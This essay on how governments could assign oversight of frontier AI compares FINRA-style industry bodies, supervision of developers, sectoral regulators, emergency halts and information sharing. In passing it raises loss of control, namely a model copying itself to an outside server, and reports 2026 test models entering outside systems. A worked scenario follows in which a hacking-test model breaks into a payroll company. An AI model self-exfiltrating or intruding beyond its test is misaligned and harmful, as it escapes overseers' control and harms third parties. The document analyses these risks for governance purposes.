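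Supporters think a private body could move faster than an agency and pay for better staff. Thomas's benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay is about $1 million a year, far above government salaries. Congress could in theory let an agency pay that much and write rules quickly, but Thomas argues that it has never done so and has repeatedly given these freedoms to supervised private bodies instead.

### Capture and accountability

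One danger is that the industry would control its own regulator. In September a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI safeguards, told Senate leaders that the government, not AI companies, should set mandatory standards. The coalition argued that technology companies had shown they could not be trusted to write the rules for their own products.

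Thomas would give independent members two or three more board seats than industry members. FINRA's board already has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Developers would elect their representatives together, so no company would have its own seat. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so it would not depend on the firms it examined.

These safeguards have weaknesses. A new independent member would need the support of most industry members and most independent members, which would let developers reject their sharpest critics. Google, Microsoft and Amazon supply much of the computing power and also build models, so the charge would make the body less independent of the industry than it seems. The supervisor's power to overrule the body is probably the best protection, but it works only while the supervisor is willing to use it.

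The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects for a different reason. It accepts that the risks are real and that existing agencies are badly equipped to assess them, but doubts that a private regulator would stay independent. A 1934 law let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in. When self-regulation fell short, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975. Cato argues that an AI body able to keep a company's product off the market would face the same pressure for government control.

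American constitutional law adds to that pressure, because Congress cannot give coercive power to a private group without government supervision. At an early stage of a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, an appeals court decided that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Cato argues that a loosely supervised private body uses public power without enough accountability, while tight supervision brings the approvals and delays that the body was supposed to avoid.

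Thomas accepts that a federal supervisor must approve the body's rules, but would restrict the subjects on which it can edit them, so that a politicised supervisor could not take over the drafting. Thomas and Cato disagree more about who should hold the power to coerce. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas sees a private board as the best remaining protection against political interference. Cato wants a federal agency to make decisions such as suspending a model, or to review them promptly and independently before they take effect. Both concerns are reasonable, because an official whom the president can dismiss may stop or allow a model for political reasons, and voters cannot remove a private board that does the same.

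Cato proposes several small bodies, each attached to an existing agency, instead of one large one. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would keep them informed, decide which models were powerful enough to be covered and set a minimum standard for tests. Each body would have supervisors who understood its subject, and Congress would find it easier to keep coercive powers in public hands.

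This plan would also create more boundaries between agencies. Cato itself warns that developers might try to come under the most lenient one. Loss of control, which Cato lists among the dangers of frontier AI, does not obviously fall to any agency. A model that copies itself to an outside server might look like a cyber problem at first, but a cybersecurity agency might not know how the model's training had led it to do that. Unless CAISI explicitly took responsibility for loss of control, the new system could begin with no agency in charge of it.

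### Which tasks have an owner

| Arrangement | Setting safety standards for models | Testing before release | Stopping a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Act, which the AI Office enforces | The developer; the AI Office can run its own tests | AI Office |
| US, December 2026 | Nobody at federal level; some states make developers publish their own | CAISI, if the developer agrees | No dedicated power; the Commerce Department has used export controls |
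| FRONTIER Act | Developers, in published frameworks | Developers; private verifiers check the largest ones | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Private verifiers | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Secretary of Commerce |
| FINRA-style body | The body, with the supervisor's approval | The body's staff | The body before release, the supervisor afterwards |

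Every proposal specifies who would stop a dangerous model, which the UK has not done. The proposals differ more over whether the developer, a firm it hires, an industry body or the government should test models.

Regulators have weaker powers over smaller faults that come from the model. Suppose an update makes a model give slightly wrong doses, and ten patients die in different hospitals over a year. This is far below the July FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. American health regulators could act more easily against the makers of the medical tools than against the model's developer. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules might let the families sue, if a court counted wrong advice as an unintended action by the model. In the EU, the AI Office could at least investigate the developer, but its power to order a repair would again depend on whether the fault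 counted as a systemic risk or a breach of the developer's duties.

Suspending a model can also do harm, and it is less clear who would weigh that harm. By the time the Secretary of Commerce wanted to suspend a model, hospitals might be using it to read scans and banks to detect fraud. The summary of the July FRONTIER Act includes a hearing for the developer but no duty to consult the agencies responsible for hospitals or banks. If those agencies thought a sudden suspension would cause more deaths than it prevented, they would need a way to tell the Secretary within hours, and somebody would have to settle the disagreement.

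## Assigning oversight of frontier AI

A government that wants to oversee frontier AI must assign five duties: supervising developers, overseeing how other organisations use their models, monitoring risks common to many sectors, sharing information between regulators, and taking charge in an emergency. The UK's experience in finance suggests how to assign each one, but some of its lessons are less useful for AI because AI differs from banking.

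In *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 working paper for the OECD, the financial law scholar Philipp Paech identifies six problems that financial regulators faced and digital regulators now face too. For example, regulators know less than the firms they oversee, and by the time they act, bad practices may be hard to undo. Paech draws on eighteen case studies of the 2008 crisis and the later growth of digital finance, according to LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026). He expects good digital regulation to cost as much as the financial reforms did. The paper covers the whole digital economy, so its lessons are fairly general.

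Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, compared AI with finance, medicines and climate policy for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They found that gathering evidence about a risk often requires regulation, which weakens the case for waiting until the risks of AI are clear.

### Supervising developers

The FSA had full responsibility for supervising Northern Rock, RBS and HBOS, and still supervised them badly. Naming a supervisor for AI developers is therefore a first step, but it does not ensure that they will be supervised well.

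The law also has to define what the supervisor oversees. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that it should be the whole company, as with banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A widely used AI model can also become riskier after release, because attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards. By contrast, medicines rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one product at a time.

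Laws that apply only to models above a certain size can also miss important ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the training threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Other dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than from a model, such as letting a foreign government steal a training method or failing to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

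Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general AI. A company could split itself up to stay below the limit, but banking law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one. The more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer. Similarly, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank were below the size threshold for the strictest American supervision, but their failures in 2023 still threatened the financial system, as INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* points out. An AI supervisor could deal with the risk from smaller developers if it had the power to cover those whose models proved dangerous in government tests.

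Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, recommends the methods of bank supervision, which combine wide access to information with discretion over how to respond. A law would ban companies from training models above a certain size unless they accepted supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, observe meetings and question staff. At first they might just spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Supervision suits a field in which nobody yet knows which fixed rules would work. But it gives officials a lot of discretion, and in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* Wills accepts that governments should use it only where no other approach would succeed.

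The number of staff needed to supervise frontier AI companies looks manageable. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the US Federal Reserve in 2014 had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important banking groups. At the same ratio, the three to six American companies that the essay places at the frontier of AI would need 45 to 120 supervisors. The UK's AI Security Institute already has a technical staff of roughly that size.

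A harder problem is that AI has no agreed measure of safety comparable to bank capital. When a supervisor orders a bank to raise its capital ratio, the order is clear. The essay argues that the lack of such a measure for AI strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. That is probably right, but the lack of a measure also makes an unpopular order harder to defend. Developers could challenge the supervisor to prove the danger, as Mervyn King imagined banks doing before 2008. One solution is to require developers to make a "safety case" before release, as *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The supervisor could then reject a weak argument without proving that the model was dangerous.

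The essay also describes financial supervisors as mainly checking whether a firm manages its risks well and occasionally investigating more deeply. The FSA worked much the same way and rarely asked whether a bank's business made sense. An AI supervisor should therefore routinely test models itself.

It would also have to avoid becoming too close to the companies, which can offer its staff much higher pay. The Regulatory Review's *Medical AI Regulators Should Learn from the Global Financial Crisis* (2021) makes regulators' independence one of its main lessons from the failure of the UK's approach before 2008. Wills's remedies include moving supervisors between companies at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised. None of this guarantees that supervision will succeed. Tarullo (2026) notes that after three American banks failed in 2023,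 almost everyone, including the banking agencies, put considerable blame on supervision.

In the UK, oversight of frontier AI could go to the AI Security Institute, a new body or an existing digital regulator such as Ofcom. *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (MacCarthy, 2023) argues against giving this role to a digital regulator, in the context of a proposed American agency for social media, search engines and online marketplaces. MacCarthy wanted that agency to regulate AI within those industries, as any sectoral regulator would, and another body to oversee the developers of general purpose models if Congress decided to regulate them.

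The FSA's history supports MacCarthy's argument. The FSA's wide remit left it little time to check that banks were sound, and Ofcom's remit is already wide, covering broadcasting, telecoms, post and online safety. But the argument does not rule out a separate regulator for developers. The Institute has the most relevant expertise, though developers might share less with it informally if it could give them orders.

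Any British supervisor would have limited power over AI developers, because most of them are American. The FSA was the home regulator of RBS and HBOS and could have forced them to hold more capital, but the UK can do little more to a company in California than restrict its business in Britain. Koonin accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI, but sees structural obstacles to regulating frontier development, which takes place around the world.

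Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, suggests making access to a country's market conditional on following its rules. This worked in Italy in 2023, when the data protection authority barred ChatGPT and OpenAI restored the service in late April after addressing the authority's concerns. The UK is a smaller market than the EU or the US, so its threat to block access would be more credible if used to enforce a request for documents than a demand to change how a company trains its models. Oxford Martin AIGI's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* concludes that a British law must cover foreign companies, but adds that well-designed rules can also influence them by setting an example.

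### Overseeing uses

The FSA neglected banks' soundness while it worked on the treatment of customers, which is a good reason to separate jobs that need different skills. The same reasoning applies to AI, because people who can judge whether a diagnostic tool helps patients can rarely judge how a developer trains its models. Sectoral regulators should therefore keep responsibility for how AI is used in their sectors.

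Under twin peaks, the PRA and the FCA both supervise the same bank, so each can look for the cause of a problem there. In AI, by contrast, a fault may start at a developer and cause harm in a hospital, and the health regulator may have no way to find out what went wrong. Sectoral regulators therefore need the right to refer a suspected fault to the developers' supervisor. The supervisor should have to reply by a deadline and be able to order a repair, even when the fault is far from catastrophic. The EU's AI law leaves this unclear.

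Regulators also need to hear about faults, and the record in medicine is discouraging. Davies and Smakman cite an estimate that about 90% of adverse drug reactions in the UK go unreported under a voluntary scheme. In a European study of cancer medicines, companies missed the deadline for 47% of their post-approval requirements. Hospital staff are unlikely to report AI faults more reliably, since they may not realise that a tool caused an error. Davies and Smakman also suggest a service like the Financial Ombudsman for people harmed by AI. It could direct complaints to the right regulator and identify problems that many people report.

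Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that regulating uses of AI can be more burdensome than regulating developers, because it affects far more organisations. They cite a Texas bill that might have required an employer to write an impact assessment for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement. The UK has mostly avoided this by applying existing laws to AI. But uses such as recruitment, which no regulator routinely inspects, still need a body with the responsibility and budget to oversee them.

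### Watching for risks common to many sectors

Before 2008, the Bank of England could warn about risks to the whole financial system but could not make anyone act on them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* finds a similar problem in frontier AI, where identifying a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it, and reviewing models one at a time does not address risks that build up across the industry.

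The financial remedy suits some of these risks better than others. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) traces systemic risk in finance to five sources: short-term funding of long-term assets, heavy borrowing, exposure to the same losses, close links between firms, and services that nobody can replace. If thousands of organisations use one AI model, they share its faults and may have nothing to replace it with. But using AI does not expose a hospital to anything like a bank run.

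*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* calls the dangers of different companies' AI agents interacting "very speculative" and suggests leaving them until later. Waiting may be reasonable for agents, but a fault in one widely used model could already cause trouble in many places at once.

The UK's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) studies such risks only within finance. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, for example, it considers what could happen if banks and insurers relied more on AI for their main decisions. The central teams planned in the 2023 white paper for monitoring AI risks had no power to direct regulators.

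Davies and Smakman think AI may need something like bank stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a bad scenario and check whether it has enough capital to absorb them. AI has no equivalent of capital and, according to INSEAD Knowledge, no record of past crises from which to estimate losses. A simpler exercise could still be useful, such as asking fifty hospitals, banks and energy companies what would stop working if a particular model became unavailable for three days, and what they would use instead. If forty named the same alternative, officials would learn that its supplier might not have enough capacity for them all, which none of the forty could have discovered alone.

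A committee like the FPC could run such exercises, but it would need a clear aim, preferably a narrow one such as preventing AI from causing serious harm in several sectors at once. Paech notes that financial supervisors could agree on stability as a goal after 2008, while digital regulators have to choose between conflicting aims such as privacy, competition and free expression. A committee told to balance all of these would probably produce vague advice.

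The committee's members could include the developers' supervisor, the main sectoral regulators and outside experts whose job is to challenge the rest. The pension fund crisis of 2022 shows why it matters which regulators the committee can direct, because the FPC could direct the PRA and the FCA but not the Pensions Regulator. AI could cause trouble in almost any sector, so ministers would need to be able to extend the committee's powers to more regulators quickly. The committee might, for example, direct the health and financial regulators to make sure that essential services could run for a day without a particular model, and let them decide how.

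The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had decades of evidence about mortgages and bank failures when it started work. An AI committee would know much less about how AI can go wrong, so its mistakes could do serious harm. Its directions should therefore lapse after a year unless it can justify renewing them.

### Sharing information

Permission to share information was often not enough in finance. Before the 2022 crisis, nobody regularly collected figures on how much pension funds had borrowed. Paech gives a much larger example from before 2008, when a "shadow banking" sector of about $60 trillion did much of what banks do, almost entirely out of regulators' sight. Paech concludes that governments have to create reporting duties before they need the information. This lesson applies to AI with little change, and the need may be greater. INSEAD Knowledge argues that the gap in knowledge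 between companies and regulators is wider in AI than in finance, and likely to grow.

Information about frontier AI risks is still shared largely ad hoc. On 7 April 2026 the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the heads of five major banks about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Anthropic also worked with the government to let a small group of companies use the model to strengthen their defences. The briefing gave the banks a valuable warning, but organisations outside these groups had no right to one.

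A more reliable system would require developers to report serious incidents and near misses, including those in internal tests, to their supervisor within perhaps 24 hours of discovering them. The supervisor would have to warn every regulator whose sector might be affected. Sectoral regulators would also report suspected faults to the supervisor, so that it could connect an error in a hospital with a similar one in a bank.

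Badly designed duties can discourage companies from looking for problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this point about laws that would apply to a developer only once its model showed a dangerous property. A duty to report incidents would have the same weakness if each report led to a fine, so the penalty for hiding an incident should be much larger than the penalty for having one. Wills adds that a supervisor holding developers' secrets would attract hackers. The supervisor should therefore share only what others need, such as telling a health regulator which software hospitals should update without explaining how the attack works.

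### Taking command in an emergency

Alistair Darling had the authority to guarantee Northern Rock's deposits, but nobody had prepared a guarantee for him to announce. Paech finds that preparation also mattered in the United States, where officials improvised over the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008 but handled Silicon Valley Bank's failure in a more orderly way because they had procedures ready. They needed those procedures because supervisors had not kept the bank safe.

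Governments can copy the preparation used in finance but not the main financial tool, because AI has no lender of last resort. If a regulator halts a dangerous model, no equivalent institution can supply a replacement to a hospital that relies on it. The closest substitutes are an older version that the developer keeps ready or spare capacity at a rival, and someone has to arrange either one in advance. Halting the developer's version also won't stop thieves from using a copy they have already taken.

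Governments may also have less time to respond to an AI crisis than to a banking crisis. The liquid assets that banks must hold are partly meant to give governments 30 days to coordinate. INSEAD Knowledge suggests that a serious AI crisis would need a response within a day.

In August 2026, Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing the development and release of advanced models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. The FSB (2026) says he called on authorities to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment". He has no power to manage model releases himself, since the Bank's authority covers finance.

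Somebody has to be able to halt a model before experts agree on how dangerous it is. One option would be to let the developers' supervisor order a halt of up to three days on its own authority. A named minister would then have to extend or end the halt, after hearing from the regulators of hospitals, banks and other users. A minister should make that decision because a longer halt may hurt some people in order to protect others.

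The government should also publish in advance the grounds for a halt. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

### Four ways to divide the duties

The UK could keep its sectoral regulators and add a coordinator. This would be the cheapest change, since a small team could organise meetings, keep a list of gaps and suggest who should deal with each one. The team would have no power over regulators or developers.

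A lead regulator for developers, working alongside the sectoral regulators, would fill the largest gap in the current system. It could also order the short emergency halt. The main danger is that each side would leave faults in models to the other, so the law would have to set out how they refer problems to each other and who must respond.

Adding a committee for system-wide risk would give one body the power to direct both the lead regulator and the sectoral regulators. The committee would add costs and take up senior officials' time, and its members might all share the same mistaken belief, as most financial experts did before 2008.

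The last option is a single regulator for all AI, from training models to using them in hospitals. Companies would know whom to call, and one chief executive would be responsible for any failure. But the regulator would need experts in every field that uses AI, and urgent cases could distract it from dangers that develop more slowly, as happened at the FSA.

Davies and Smakman's evidence on the number of regulators is mixed. In medicine, several independent bodies check one another, which makes the system more resilient when one comes under pressure. In finance, having many bodies has caused coordination problems, and some people argue that small specialised regulators are easier for an industry to influence.

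### A test that reaches a real company

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* mentions models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Suppose an American developer is testing how well a new model can hack. Its staff think the test is isolated from the internet, but a mistake leaves the model connected. The model breaks into a British company that runs the payroll for hospitals and banks. The developer notices a week later, when the payroll company still hasn't.

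With a coordinator, the developer has no general duty to tell any British regulator about its test, though it might voluntarily tell the AI Security Institute or the victim. If the payroll company learns that the model reached staff records, it may have to notify the Information Commissioner's Office, which can demand information about the personal data. The police can investigate a possible crime. But nobody can order the developer to stop testing on the grounds that its methods are unsafe, and the coordinator can warn other sectors only if somebody tells it first.

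A lead regulator would receive a report within a day of the developer's discovery. It could demand the test records, order a halt and ask all other developers whether they had made the same mistake. It would also have to warn the health and financial regulators, which would each decide how urgently to respond.

The committee could help if one of those regulators were slow, though it would not speed up the halt. It could direct both regulators to make hospitals and banks check their connections to the payroll company within two days. Later, it could consider whether such tests posed a wider danger.

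A single AI regulator could obtain the facts and order the halt just as well as a lead regulator, but it would still need other regulators. The payroll company in this example does not use AI, and its customers need not use it either. An AI regulator would have no authority over how a hospital protects its payroll, so it would have to warn the health regulator.

| Arrangement | Who learns of it | Who can demand facts | Who can order a halt | Who informs other sectors |
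|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral regulators with a coordinator | Whoever the developer or victim tells | ICO on personal data; police on a possible crime | Nobody on general safety grounds | Coordinator, if it hears |
| Lead regulator beside sectoral regulators | Lead regulator, by law | Lead regulator | Lead regulator, then a minister | Lead regulator, by law |
| The same, with a system-wide committee | Lead regulator, then the committee | Lead regulator | Lead regulator, then a minister | Lead regulator; the committee can also direct a response |
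| One AI regulator for everything | AI regulator, by law | AI regulator | AI regulator, then a minister | AI regulator, which must still contact regulators outside AI |

The lead regulator makes the biggest difference in this case. The committee would help more with a slower danger, such as growing dependence on one model, which no single regulator may regard as urgent. A government could therefore create the lead regulator first. The committee could at first require regulators to follow its recommendations or explain why not, and gain the power to direct them once it had shown that it understood the risks.

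The table assumes that the developer obeys. A company that wanted to keep its UK customers would have some reason to obey a British order, but British officials could not enter a Californian office to check that the test had stopped, and would need American officials to do that. Unless the two governments agree in advance to warn each other, a British regulator might first hear of an incident when the developer publishes its account.
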